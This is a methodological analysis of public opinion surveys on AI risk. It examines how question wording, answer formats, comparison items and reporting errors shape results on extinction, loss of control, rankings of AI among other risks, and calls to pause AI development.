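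Results also depend on whether respondents choose a phrase or give a percentage. In April, Rethink Priorities offered phrases and estimated that 66% of Americans considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June it asked for a percentage. Only 13% gave zero, and half gave 15% or more. The June question covered a longer period, up to 2100, but that can't account for the whole difference. People who would call an event "not at all likely" will apparently give it a 5 or 10% chance if asked for a number. In its 2023 review of American polls, AI Impacts called the results on extinction risk "striking but misleading" because they are so sensitive to framing.

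Reports on likelihood questions can make respondents sound more certain than they are. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo in October 2025. In that survey, 61% also thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right, more than one respondent in ten must have called both outcomes likely. The two answers are compatible, since AI could do enormous damage without being smarter than people, but "somewhat likely" is also an easy answer to give to several scenarios in a row.

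Another objection, to questions about both concern and likelihood, is that most people had never thought about extinction from AI before a pollster raised it, so their answers may have little effect on what they do. Defenders of the questions reply that first reactions still matter, because they show how the public might respond if the subject became prominent. The evidence for the objection is strong, at least for voting, because voters who thought extinction from AI likely ranked AI among their two most important issues about as often as voters overall. In the voter poll of 29 May to 3 June 2026 that Jain discussed, 27% of respondents called extinction from AI likely, and 25% both called it likely and left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so were about 7% of those who called extinction likely, while 6% of all voters ranked AI in their top two.

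### Choosing from a list, and answering without one

In the nine-country survey of August 2025, YouGov asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The question did not ask them to rate their concern or the likelihood of extinction. Depending on the country, 9–16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" and 53–65% chose nuclear war. *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* (English, Posthofen and colleagues, 2026) gives the nine-country averages as 61% for nuclear war, 40% for climate change, 30% for a pandemic, 14% for the bees dying out and 13% for AI.

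The question ranks causes of extinction against one another, so it can't support English and colleagues' inference that the public seems unlikely to regard AI as an existential threat. A respondent who thinks that nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and AI could each end humanity has to leave one out, and she might stop after choosing two. In the American version of the survey, from 14 to 16 August, the percentages for all the causes add up to 208, so respondents chose about two on average.

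Those American results depend heavily on the format of the question. In late June, 43% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race. Seven weeks later, using the same panel, YouGov found that 16% included AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Timing could explain the gap only if opinion had collapsed between the two polls, and nothing else in the polls suggests that it did. People given the list could choose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) or an asteroid (22%) instead of AI, whereas the question about concern didn't limit how many threats they could worry about.

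A list of possible causes can still measure change if its wording stays the same. In Britain, YouGov found that 5% chose robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and the May 2023 statement. It was the only cause whose share rose in those last 15 months. Britons had become more likely to name AI as the cause, but the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed about the same.

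A list of possible causes also reminds people of ones they might not have thought of. Elsey and Moss (2024) avoided this in *British public perception of existential risks* by asking adults in Great Britain to write down three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They ran the survey for Rethink Priorities from 31 July to 2 August 2024 and recruited participants through Prolific. They kept 1,452 people after quality checks and weighted the results to match the British adult population. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Mentions of robots counted as AI, but mentions of technology in general did not.

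An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted as a possible cause of human extinction, about the same share as natural disasters (10%). Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37% and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes with 25%. In earlier, smaller surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, about 7% of respondents in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands named AI unprompted.

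The British list of 2023 and the unprompted question of 2024 aren't directly comparable, because people chose about two answers from the list, while nearly everyone in the later survey gave three. A rough adjustment is to calculate each cause's share of all the answers. Per hundred people, climate change received 38 of about 200 answers on the list and 58 of about 300 in the unprompted survey, or 19% both times. AI's share was 8.5% on the list (17 answers) and 3% in the unprompted survey (9 answers). Having a list nearly tripled AI's share but made no difference to climate change's.

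Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, both of which they call speculative. People may not think of AI until a pollster mentions it, but then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but keep quiet for fear of looking silly, in which case its appearance on a list makes it an acceptable answer. The 9% is a fair measure of how many people have AI in mind if the first explanation is right, but too low if the second is. A pollster could distinguish between them by asking people who left AI out whether the idea had occurred to them.

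Neither format measures how likely people think AI is to cause human extinction. A respondent who lists AI third may think it has a one in a thousand chance of doing so, and may have listed it because they couldn't think of another cause.

### Separating wording from country and date

Comparisons between results are most reliable when only one thing differs. The table below compares the formats and gives the most likely source of each difference, which is less certain where two things changed together.

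| Comparison | Results | What changed | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, April 2023: two polls on concern | 46% and 46% | Question order, the chance to answer "impossible", eight other causes | No difference, unless the changes cancelled out |
| US, April 2023: concern and likelihood, same people | AI: 46% and 44%. Act of God: 42% and 62% | What people judged | Wording, with an effect that depends on the cause |
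| US, April 2023: likelihood with no stated period and within 50 years | 44% and 22% | Period, answer options, sample | Mostly wording |
| US, summer 2025: concern and choice from a list | 43% and 16% | Format, seven weeks | Wording |
| Britain: list in 2023 and unprompted question in 2024 | 17% and 9% | List removed, number of answers, 100-year limit, sample, one year | Mostly wording |
| Britain: same list in 2022 and 2023 | 7% and 17% | 15 months | Date |
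| US: same concern question in April 2023 and late 2024 | 46% and 36% | 20 months | Date |
| Nine countries, October 2023: same statement | 40% to 56% agreed | Country, language | Country, including habits in answering surveys |
| Nine countries, August 2025: same list | 9% to 16% chose AI | Country, language | Country |
| US: statement in June and October 2023 | 26% and at most 13% disagreed | Sample, possibly the answer options and the words "from AI", four months | Unclear, but probably not the date |
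| Six shared countries: statement in 2023 and list in 2025 | In each, at least 40% agreed and at most 16% chose AI | Format, two years | Mostly wording |

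## Questions about loss of control

People can expect an AI system to escape its operators' control without expecting it to end humanity, so surveys need separate questions about loss of control. Three multi-country surveys include such questions. Deltapoll's October 2023 survey had one item on humans losing control of AI and another on extinction. In its annual survey of predictions for the year ahead, the polling company Ipsos asked about an AI program that nobody can shut down. Ipsos also asked about an AI-based defence system in a 2023 survey for the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly defence conference.

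Both Ipsos surveys belong in the earlier table of multi-country surveys, where only Deltapoll's had a question about loss of control. They are easy to miss because most of their questions are not about AI. Useful search phrases are "rogue artificial intelligence", "can't be shut down" and "human control".

### A rogue program in the coming year

Ipsos conducted interviews for the 2023 edition of its predictions survey from 21 October to 4 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The full question appears in Ipsos' *Long Methodology Disclosure Statement* (2022), which covers the Australian sample. Respondents judged how likely it was that "a rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" would cause "significant havoc" in their country in 2023. They could answer very likely, fairly likely, fairly unlikely, very unlikely or don't know. The item was one of 28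 possible events, ranging from higher inflation to a rocket leaving for Mars, presented in random order. Ipsos ran the survey without a sponsor.

On average across the countries, 27% called the event likely and 54% called it unlikely. The remaining 19% or so didn't know.

The item is more specific than most questions about AI risk because it gives a period, a culprit and a place, but it doesn't define how much harm counts as havoc. One respondent may picture a week without hospital computers, and another thousands of deaths. "Rogue program" could also suggest a self-spreading computer virus, so some people who answered "likely" may have been expecting ordinary cybercrime. Ipsos itself seems to have read the item broadly. Its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) called it surprising that the result hadn't changed in the year of the CrowdStrike outage, when computers around the world crashed because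 of a security company's faulty update, not an AI system resisting shutdown.

In the 2023 edition, 22% of respondents to the same list thought it likely that an asteroid would hit the Earth within the year, and 18% thought it likely that aliens would visit. Some of them may have been joking or clicking through the list quickly, and others may believe in alien visitors. Since roughly a fifth of people in this survey will call a very improbable event likely, the AI result is best read against that baseline. It was only 5 points above the asteroid result and 9 points above the alien result.

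The alien item is the better check because the asteroid item doesn't specify a size. Small asteroids enter the atmosphere every year, so a well-informed respondent could reasonably answer "very likely".

Subtracting the share of respondents who expected aliens from the share who expected a rogue AI program doesn't show how many really expected rogue AI, because the averages don't show how much the two groups overlapped. The share who expected rogue AI but not aliens could be anywhere from about 9%, if everyone who expected aliens also expected rogue AI, to 27%, if nobody expected both. Narrowing that range would require the individual answers.

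Far too many respondents also rate more plausible events as likely. In the same edition, 48% thought it likely that someone would use nuclear weapons in a conflict during 2023, and nobody did. Respondents seem to call an event likely when they fear it or can easily picture it, so the percentages are poor forecasts. They are more useful for comparing one item with another, or one year with the next.

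### In one country or around the world

Ipsos' *Global Advisor 2024 Predictions* (2023) gives two versions of the item. The summary slide places the havoc "in my country", while the slide with national results places it "globally". The slides for the 2023 and 2025 editions have the same mismatch. The two versions could produce different answers, since someone in Peru might expect a rogue program to cause havoc in the United States but not at home. The questionnaire for the 2023 edition used the national version, with the name of each respondent's own country.

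"Globally" may be left over from the first time Ipsos asked the question. *8 in 10 Urban Indians believe Circa 2022 will be better*, an article on the Indian advertising news site afaqs, described one item in the 2022 edition as a program that could cause global havoc and another as a global IT shutdown caused by foreign hackers. A year later, the questionnaire limited both events to the respondent's country. If Ipsos changed the wording, the result of 27% in both editions comes from two different questions. Only the 2022 questionnaire can confirm this, because the article may have paraphrased the items.

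Ipsos' own article on the 2023 edition, *Global predictions for 2023*, contains a much larger error. It reports that nearly half of people expected a rogue AI program to cause havoc, down 15 points in a year. Ipsos' later slides give 27% for both years. The wrong figures fit a different question in the same survey, which asked whether the global economy would be stronger in the coming year; 46% said yes, down 15 points from 61%. Ipsos may have taken the numbers from the wrong row.

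The World Economic Forum (2023) reported the 27% correctly but softened the item, describing a rogue program that will "cause problems around the world" and omitting the most important detail, that nobody can shut the program down. The Forum cited the result to show that many people shared a journalist's unease about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Ipsos had finished its interviews four months before that release, when most respondents could not yet have used any chatbot of that kind.

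The Forum also gave the sample as 24,471 adults in 34 countries. Ipsos interviewed that many people in 36 countries, but it didn't ask this question in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. The AI result therefore comes from a somewhat smaller sample than is usually quoted.

### The item from 2021 to 2027

Ipsos names each edition after the year respondents are asked to predict and interviews them the autumn before. The table gives the average share who called each event likely. A dash means Ipsos published no figure.

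| Edition | Interviews | Rogue AI | Asteroid strike | Visit by aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Late 2020 | — | 15% | 12% |
| 2022 | 22 October–5 November 2021 | 27% | 16% | 14% |
| 2023 | 21 October–4 November 2022 | 27% | 22% | 18% |
| 2024 | 20 October–3 November 2023 | 35% | 22% | — |
| 2025 | 25 October–8 November 2024 | 35% | 21% | 18% |
| 2026 | 24 October–7 November 2025 | — | — | — |

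The AI item almost certainly began with the 2022 edition, because Ipsos' chart of the results starts there. The 2021 edition had different items on related subjects. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported that 36% thought it likely that robots would look, think and speak like humans within a year. It also reported that 16% thought human extinction likely, the same share as for the discovery that ghosts really exist. The extinction item named no cause, so it doesn't measure concern about AI, and its result is close to the lowest in the survey.

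Ipsos' *Global Advisor 2022 Predictions* (2021) gives a sample of 22,023 adults in 33 countries for the first round that included the AI item. The World Economic Forum's *Here are five things to be optimistic about in 2022* (2021) reports 27% for that item, alongside 34% for the use of nuclear weapons and 38% for an attack by foreign hackers.

A year later the AI result was still 27%, but the results for other disasters had risen: nuclear weapons use by 14 points, hacking by 6, the asteroid by 6 and aliens by 4. The gap between the AI and asteroid items shrank from 11 points to 5. Ipsos described a general mood of anxiety after a year of war and inflation, but expectations of rogue AI didn't rise with it. The AI item's change from "globally" to the respondent's own country could have held its result down, although the hacking item seems to have changed in the same way and still rose.

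The clearest change came in the autumn of 2023, when the share who called rogue AI likely rose from 27% to 35%, while the share who said the same of the asteroid stayed at 22%. A general rise in pessimism or careless answering would probably have raised both. The share who called rogue AI unlikely fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who didn't know stayed at about 19%, so the net movement was from "unlikely" to "likely".

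Part of the 8-point rise comes from a change in the list of countries. The Philippines, Portugal and New Zealand joined, while Denmark, Ireland and Israel left. In the 31 countries with results from both years, the average rise was 7 points. The figure rose in 28 of them, by 10 points or more in 12, and fell slightly in Germany, India and Thailand.

ChatGPT's release, the open letter calling for a pause and the May 2023 statement on extinction all came during those twelve months, so the survey can't show which of them changed people's minds. People also began to expect more of the technology in general. In the 2024 edition, half of respondents thought it likely that robots would look, think and speak like humans within a year, up from 36% three years before.

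The result stayed at 35% in the autumn of 2024, and 48% called the event unlikely. Since 18% expected aliens that year, at least 17% of people must have expected rogue AI but not aliens. Two years earlier, that minimum was 9%. This increase is better evidence of a change in opinion about AI than the rise in the overall percentage, because it allows for people who answer "likely" to nearly everything.

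YouGov's polls offer a partial check on Ipsos' figures for the United States. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending the human race fell from 43% in November 2023 to 36% a year later. Ipsos' figure for rogue AI among Americans fell only from 35% to 34%. Sampling error could explain the difference between the two declines, so the two series don't clearly conflict.

The AI item disappeared from the published results the following year. Ipsos' *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), based on interviews with 23,642 adults in 30 countries, has only two items on AI, both about work. Of those interviewed, 67% expected AI to eliminate many jobs in their country, and 43% expected it to create many. The asteroid, the aliens, nuclear weapons and a new pandemic are also missing. Since Ipsos left out a whole group of disasters, the omission isn't evidence that it had lost interest in rogue AI in particular.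 It may also have asked questions that it didn't publish.

The series therefore has four results, the last from November 2024. Interviews for each of the past five editions began between 20 and 25 October, and the reports came out in December. If Ipsos keeps to that schedule, the 2027 edition will appear in December 2026, and its questionnaire will show whether Ipsos has asked the question again.

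Anyone citing the series should also check its basic details, which vary within a single report. The cover of the 2025 edition gives 31 countries, but the charts list 33. In the 2026 edition, notes on the slides date the interviews from 27 October to 4 November, while the methodology page gives 24 October to 7 November. The safer sources are the methodology page for dates and the charts for the number of countries.

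### National results

Ipsos publishes the national results as bar charts. Text copied from the PDF files separates the country names from the percentages, so a reader can easily pair a country with its neighbour's figure. The columns showing change from the previous year can be used to check the pairing. For example, the 2025 edition lists Malaysia at 64%, up 6 points, which matches its 58% in the 2024 edition. The figures match in this way for all 32 countries that took part in both editions.

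The table covers the nine countries in Deltapoll's survey and five others. The 2023 figures are the 2024 figures minus the published change, so rounding could make them a point too high or too low.

| Country | Rogue AI, 2023 edition | Rogue AI, 2024 edition | Rogue AI, 2025 edition | Asteroid, 2025 edition | Aliens, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 17% | 33% | 27% | 17% | 13% |
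| France | 25% | 35% | 35% | 15% | 9% |
| Germany | 32% | 31% | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| Great Britain | 21% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| Italy | 22% | 29% | 35% | 16% | 16% |
| Japan | 18% | 23% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Singapore | 34% | 43% | 36% | 22% | 17% |
| South Korea | 29% | 38% | 35% | 16% | 14% |
| United States | 25% | 35% | 34% | 19% | 17% |
| China | 36% | 48% | 32% | 17% | 17% |
| Hungary | 12% | 19% | 17% | 9% | 11% |
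| India | 53% | 52% | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| Indonesia | 47% | 51% | 54% | 48% | 25% |
| Malaysia | 53% | 58% | 64% | 45% | 27% |

India's results show why the comparison items matter. There, 53% of respondents expected rogue AI, but just as many expected aliens and nearly as many expected an asteroid. The AI figure is therefore weak evidence of a specific fear of AI, though the same figure would have been stronger evidence in France. In the 2025 edition, India ranked third of 33 countries on the AI item but last by how far the AI figure exceeded the alien figure. France ranked joint twelfth on the AI item and fourth by that gap.

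This adjustment is rough because it assumes that people who call an alien visit likely would call anything likely, but some may believe in aliens. In some countries, using the asteroid item instead gives a different result. The share of Indonesians who expected rogue AI was 29 points higher than the share who expected aliens, but only 6 points higher than the share who expected an asteroid. Acquiescence probably explains part of the high figures in some countries, but neither comparison can measure its effect exactly.

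The comparison items also help explain a sudden change in China. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the share of Chinese respondents who expected rogue AI fell by 16 points, while the share who expected an asteroid fell by 19 and the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12. Chinese respondents' answers about disasters in general changed, perhaps because the mood had improved or because the sample was different, so the fall for rogue AI doesn't necessarily show growing confidence in AI.

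Many of the smaller changes can't be interpreted. Ipsos gives its online polls a precision of about 3.5 points either way for 1,000 interviews and 5 points for 500. For a change between two samples of the same size, the margins are about 4.9 and 7.1 points. With about 1,000 interviews a year, the usual number for Ipsos in larger countries, the 10-point rises in Britain, France and the United States in 2023 were too large to be chance, but Britain's 4-point fall a year later could easily have been.

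### Worry about humans losing control

Deltapoll measured worry rather than likelihood. It reported that more than half of adults in nearly all nine countries were worried, but that result covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as humans losing control of AI. The data tables give the national percentages needed to compare countries, such as Germany and Japan, on loss of control alone.

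Ipsos began interviewing for its 2024 edition a week after Deltapoll finished, and it covered all nine of the same countries. Its figures for rogue AI ranged from 23% in Japan to 43% in Singapore and averaged 33%. So in a typical country from this group, many people who worried about losing control of AI didn't expect a rogue program to cause havoc in their own country within a year.

The two answers don't conflict, since a mother may worry that her children will grow up with machines nobody can control, yet see no chance of it happening by next December. The time limit probably explains much of the gap, and may also explain much of the gap between the two American polls on the likelihood of extinction.

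"Losing control" can also mean something less extreme than being unable to shut a program down. An employee whose firm lets software decide who gets a loan might say that people have already lost control, even though the firm could quickly switch the software off. Her worry would fit Deltapoll's wording but not Ipsos'.

### AI-based defence systems

Ipsos' press release *Attack of the Drones* (17 November 2023) reports the survey for the Halifax forum. On average across 30 countries, 60% of people were concerned about an AI-based defence system becoming "a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control". In the predictions survey from the same autumn, 35% said a rogue program was likely to cause havoc.

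The Halifax item describes a far worse event, but more people endorsed it. People can be concerned about a remote possibility, and the item set no time limit. It also named a military system, so someone who dislikes armed drones may have expressed concern about the weapons themselves, whether or not she thought they could escape control. The press release's title mentions drones, which encourages that reading, but respondents wouldn't have seen the title.

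The title also replaces "concerned" with a stronger word, saying that six in ten people "perceive" a threat, which suggests they think the danger already exists.

After this item, Ipsos asked whether respondents' governments could respond to such a threat, and 43% were confident that theirs could. The two shares add up to 103%, so between 3% and 43% of people were both concerned and confident. Someone in that group might imagine a defence system that escapes for a few hours before the army destroys it. Most questions about loss of control leave out whether people could regain it, even though that is one of the main differences between an accident and a permanent catastrophe.

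The survey also had a question about AI and world peace. That question isn't about loss of control, because a government can start a war with AI weapons that obey every order.

### What each question asks people to imagine

The table compares the three items by the details they supply.

| Survey | Period | What escapes control | Harm | What respondents report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos predictions | The coming year | A rogue program that nobody can shut down | Significant havoc in their country | Likelihood | 27% in 2021 and 2022; 35% in 2023 and 2024 |
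| Deltapoll | None given | AI in general | None given | Worry | More than half in nearly all nine countries |
| Ipsos for the Halifax forum | None given | An AI-based defence system | A threat to humanity | Concern | 60% on average |

The lowest shares come from the only item that asks about likelihood and sets a deadline. The size of the harm seems to matter less, since the item about a threat to all of humanity has a much higher share than the item about havoc in one country. But the three items differ in several ways, so it's impossible to tell how much each detail contributes. A pollster could test this by randomly assigning people to see the same sentence with or without a deadline, then asking half of each group about worry and the other half about likelihood.

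Until someone runs that experiment, the items suit different purposes. Only the Ipsos predictions series has repeated results, and only it has built-in comparison items, so it is the best source on change over time. Deltapoll's question is better for showing how widespread unease is in rich countries. The Halifax question reached more countries than Deltapoll's, but it concerns a military system, so its result shouldn't be used to represent attitudes to AI in general.

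Questions about very capable AI need a separate check before they are counted as questions about loss of control. A 2025 survey by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Ipsos included the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence". Both terms describe what a system can do, not whether people can still control it. A respondent could expect superintelligence within ten years and also expect it to follow instructions. Many respondents won't know the terms, so the pollster's definition may affect their answers as much as the question does. A definition that mentions machines escaping human control suggests the danger to respondents before they answer.

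The same check applies to Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations on AI run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Its questions can change between rounds, so each round has to be checked separately. A question about whether people trust an AI system to make decisions for them is about handing over control voluntarily. It counts as a loss-of-control item only if it also covers whether they could take that control back.

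## Questions about the pace of AI, and where AI ranks among other worries

Pollsters can ask whether AI development should slow down or pause without describing a rogue program or the end of humanity. Large shares of the public say it should. When pollsters ask people to rank AI against other worries, it often comes well down the list. The French insurance company AXA got both results in a single 2023 survey.

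### A break in research, and eleventh place

For its *Future Risks Report*, AXA (2023) had Ipsos interview 19,016 adults online in 15 countries from 10 May to 14 June 2023. Ipsos interviewed 5,000 people in the United States and about 1,000 in each of the other 14 countries, which were in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), Asia and the Pacific (Australia, China, Hong Kong and Japan), Africa (Morocco and Nigeria) and North America (Mexico). The global figures combine weighted national results, but the report doesn't give the weights, so these figures may not be simple averages across countries.

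AXA also surveyed 3,226 people in 50 countries whom it calls experts, though they aren't AI specialists. Of these, 87% worked for AXA, most often in distribution, marketing or risk management, and the rest came from its professional networks.

In the survey, 70% of the public and 64% of the experts said there should be a break in research into AI and other disruptive technologies. The earlier table of multi-country surveys had only one question about the pace of AI, from Politico's poll, and this is a second. The subject was in the news because the open letter calling for a pause had appeared in March and the statement on extinction came out while Ipsos was still interviewing.

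The ranking question gave different results. Respondents chose five of 25 risks and ranked them by potential impact on society over the next five to ten years. AXA gave five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on down to one, then ranked the risks by total points. "Risks related to AI and big data" came 11th with the public, up from 19th in 2022, and fourth with the experts, up from 14th. The risks the public ranked higher included climate change, pandemics, cyber security, terrorism and pollution.

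### Why the two results don't conflict

Respondents could support a break without giving anything up, but they had to leave another risk out of their top five to include AI. A shopkeeper in Nigeria, for example, might be glad to see AI researchers take a break but rank pandemics, climate change, energy, financial instability and terrorism above AI, because any of them could close her shop. She would count towards the 70% who supported a break but give AI no points. If everyone answered as she did, support for a break would be 100% and AI would come joint last.

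The points system also hides how strongly people feel, because the ranking can't distinguish mild worry across the whole population from alarm in a minority. Each respondent had 15 points to give, an average of 0.6 per risk. A risk would average one point per person if everyone ranked it fifth, or if 20% of people ranked it first and nobody else chose it (0.2 × 5 = 1).

AXA's list may have lowered AI's rank by spreading worries about it over several options. There were separate entries for cyber security, disruptive technologies, the ethics of technology, smart and autonomous systems, and the future of work, which AXA connects with automation. Someone who fears armed robots could choose "smart and autonomous systems" instead of "AI and big data". But "AI and big data" could also attract people who care only about companies selling personal data, which would raise AI's rank.

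The 70% agreement with a break should be read just as carefully. In several of AXA's other agree-or-disagree questions, the two sides add up to 100%, so respondents probably had no "don't know" option. They also readily agreed with more optimistic statements. For example, 69% agreed that individuals, economies and society "have what it takes to fight and manage future risks", so at least 39% agreed with both that statement and a break. Half of the public agreed that technological advances create more risks than opportunities, so at least 20% wanted a break without holding that view. Many people seem to have seen a break as an ordinary precaution.

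### How a break became a halt

AXA's own publications describe the result in different words.

| Where the result appears | What 70% of the public wanted |
|---|---|
| Executive summary of the report | A break in research into AI and other disruptive technologies |
| Chapter on technology | A break from research into AI |
| Press release, 30 October 2023 | A halt to AI research |

AXA (2023) wrote in the press release that most of the public and the experts "even believe that AI research should be halted". A halt differs from a break because halted research might never restart. Someone who wants companies to stop for six months while lawmakers catch up would support a break but might well reject a halt.

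The shorter versions also leave out the other technologies. Elsewhere in the report, AXA gives quantum computing, 3D printing, nanotechnologies and the metaverse as its examples of disruptive technologies. Some of the 70% may have been thinking of those as much as of AI.

The longest version is probably closest to the questionnaire, because people who summarise a question often drop words but have little reason to add a second subject. The report doesn't confirm this, because it gives the question wording under several charts but not for this result. It is safest to quote the executive summary and attribute the wording to AXA.

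The press release also omits large differences within the two groups. Among the public, 75% of respondents in the Americas, where the survey covered the United States and Mexico, wanted a break. Among AXA's experts, support for a break ranged from 80% in Asia to 43% in Germany and 40% in France.

Three years later, L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026), a French article on the latest edition, reported that 70% had thought it necessary to "interrupt" research into AI. That verb is milder than the press release's because it allows for a restart, but the article too left out the other technologies.

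### Existential threat as a reason for choosing AI

AXA also asked respondents who had put AI in their top five what worried them most about it. Among the experts in this group, 34% chose an option about advanced AI and an "existential threat to mankind", up from 28% in 2022. Only 15% chose generative AI such as ChatGPT, an option added that year. The existential option also ranked first among the public, but the report gives no percentages for the public's answers, so the 34% applies only to experts.

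Even for the experts, the figure is easy to overstate, because it covers only those who chose AI. Roughly a third did, so about one in ten of all the experts gave the existential threat as their main worry. The option also combined two ideas, so an underwriter might have chosen it because she expected advanced AI to transform her industry, without thinking that it would kill anyone. The rise of 6 points doesn't show that individual experts changed their minds either. AI climbed ten places in their ranking that year, so the people explaining their choice in 2023 were probably a larger and different group.

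By 2026 the existential threat had dropped out of the three main reasons. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that 34% of both groups cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data, a figure unrelated to the 34% in the 2023 edition. Jobs came next, with 28% of the experts and 30% of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. If AXA still offered the existential option, no more than 28% of these experts and 30% of the public chose it. AXA may also have reworded or removed the option, which the 2026 questionnaire would show.

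### AI in AXA's ranking since 2022

The table follows AI through five editions. A dash marks a detail to look up in that year's report.

| Edition | Rank with the public | Rank with the experts | Public sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19th | 14th | — |
| 2023 | 11th | 4th | 19,016 in 15 countries |
| 2024 | — | 4th | — |
| 2025 | 7th | 4th | — |
| 2026 | 2nd | 1st | 24,000 in 19 countries |

The jump in 2026 is the largest since 2023, and the hardest to interpret. AXA shortened the list from 25 risks to 20 that year and changed its panel, so L'ADN advises caution about movements in the ranking. A person who picks five risks at random has a 20% chance of choosing AI from the longer list and a 25% chance from the shorter one. If AXA removed or merged some of the other technology options, people who used to choose those may have chosen AI instead without becoming more worried about it. AXA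 also added at least one risk, social fragmentation, which wasn't among the 25 in 2023.

L'ADN dates these changes to 2026. AI's rise from 19th to 7th in the public's ranking between 2022 and 2025 is therefore probably better evidence of growing worry than its later rise from 7th to 2nd.

Ipsos interviewed people for the 2026 edition from 14 May to 24 June, and AXA published the results on 13 October. Several heads of AI companies publicly called for slower development between the end of the interviews and publication. Their calls came too late to affect the answers, though readers could easily mistake the results for a reaction to them. According to Infobae, AXA warned that other news might have influenced respondents, including tension in the Middle East that raised energy prices, fears about Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe. Because the survey ranks risks against each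 other, news that makes people more worried about one risk can lower the rank of others.

National results from the same edition again show that a ranking can differ widely from a free choice. El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026) reports that the Spanish public ranked AI eighth, six places below its global rank. Yet 75% of Spaniards said they felt vulnerable to AI risks, compared with 67% of the public across all countries. In Spain, 88% felt vulnerable to climate change, so AI could worry three in four people and still rank below other threats. Il Giornale's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) reports that Italians ranked AI ninth.

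The 75% in the Spanish comparison may describe only Spaniards who already considered AI a leading risk, which would weaken the comparison. L'ADN says that a related result, the 9% of experts who thought the authorities were well prepared for AI risks, covers only experts who had chosen AI. The question about vulnerability may have worked the same way.

AXA doesn't seem to have repeated its question about a pause. L'ADN's article on the 2026 edition uses the 2023 figures, and would probably have used newer ones if they existed. There is a series of results for the ranking, but apparently only one for the question about a pause, collected over a few weeks in 2023.

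### Public First's survey of 15 countries

Public First's 2026 survey of 15 countries reports concern about AI as a share of respondents, rather than as a rank like AXA's. According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, energy security or geopolitical rivalries. The survey covered more than 18,000 people in Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam.

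The share of people who chose AI is hard to interpret without knowing how many concerns they could pick and how many were listed. Random choice would give AI 25% if people picked three of 12 concerns, and 42% if they picked five. GZERO Media's account includes neither number, so "just over a third" could be well above chance or below it. The ranking is safer to use, because the same limit applied to every concern on the list.

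"AI development" could refer to almost any worry about the technology. GZERO Media says the most common fears are job losses, misuse by bad actors and the loss of human control over advanced systems. It adds that many respondents called scenarios in which AI "takes control" a major source of anxiety.

If people described those scenarios in their own words, the result is unusual and valuable because it is unprompted evidence from 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. The loss-of-control questions from Ipsos and Deltapoll all named the danger for respondents. But "many" without a percentage doesn't show whether fear of AI taking control was nearly as common as fear for jobs or far rarer, or whether it was concentrated in a few countries. Public First's own report and data tables may give the count, the question and its place in the survey.

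People can rank AI among their top concerns without opposing it. A Nigerian engineer, for example, might list AI development as a concern because her country could miss out on it. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents expected AI to transform the world. Nigerians were the most likely to expect a positive effect on society, while Americans and Canadians were the most negative.

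GZERO Media (2026) published its account on 22 June, two days before Ipsos finished interviewing for AXA, so the two surveys cover roughly the same months. In both, the public placed AI above geopolitical threats. In AXA's 2023 ranking, geopolitical instability ranked two places above AI. Both surveys were too early to show whether September's calls for a slowdown changed public opinion.

### "Too fast" and "slow down"

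Rankings and lists of concerns don't show what people want done. Questions about the pace of AI come closer, but they use four main phrases, and respondents who agree are endorsing different things depending on the phrase.

| Phrase | What a respondent accepts | Who would act | What the question usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | A judgement about speed | Nobody | Any remedy |
| Slow down | Development continues at a lower speed | Sometimes governments | How much slower, and what people would wait longer for |
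| Pause | Development stops and later resumes | Rarely stated | How long, what would end it, and whether other countries would join |
| Ban | Some kind of AI becomes illegal | Lawmakers, by implication | Which systems, who would enforce it, and which benefits would be lost |

In two US polls, large majorities said AI is moving too fast. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and an AP-NORC poll that Fortune reported in October found 64%. These results don't establish a 7-point fall, because the polls had different pollsters and samples, and possibly different answer options.

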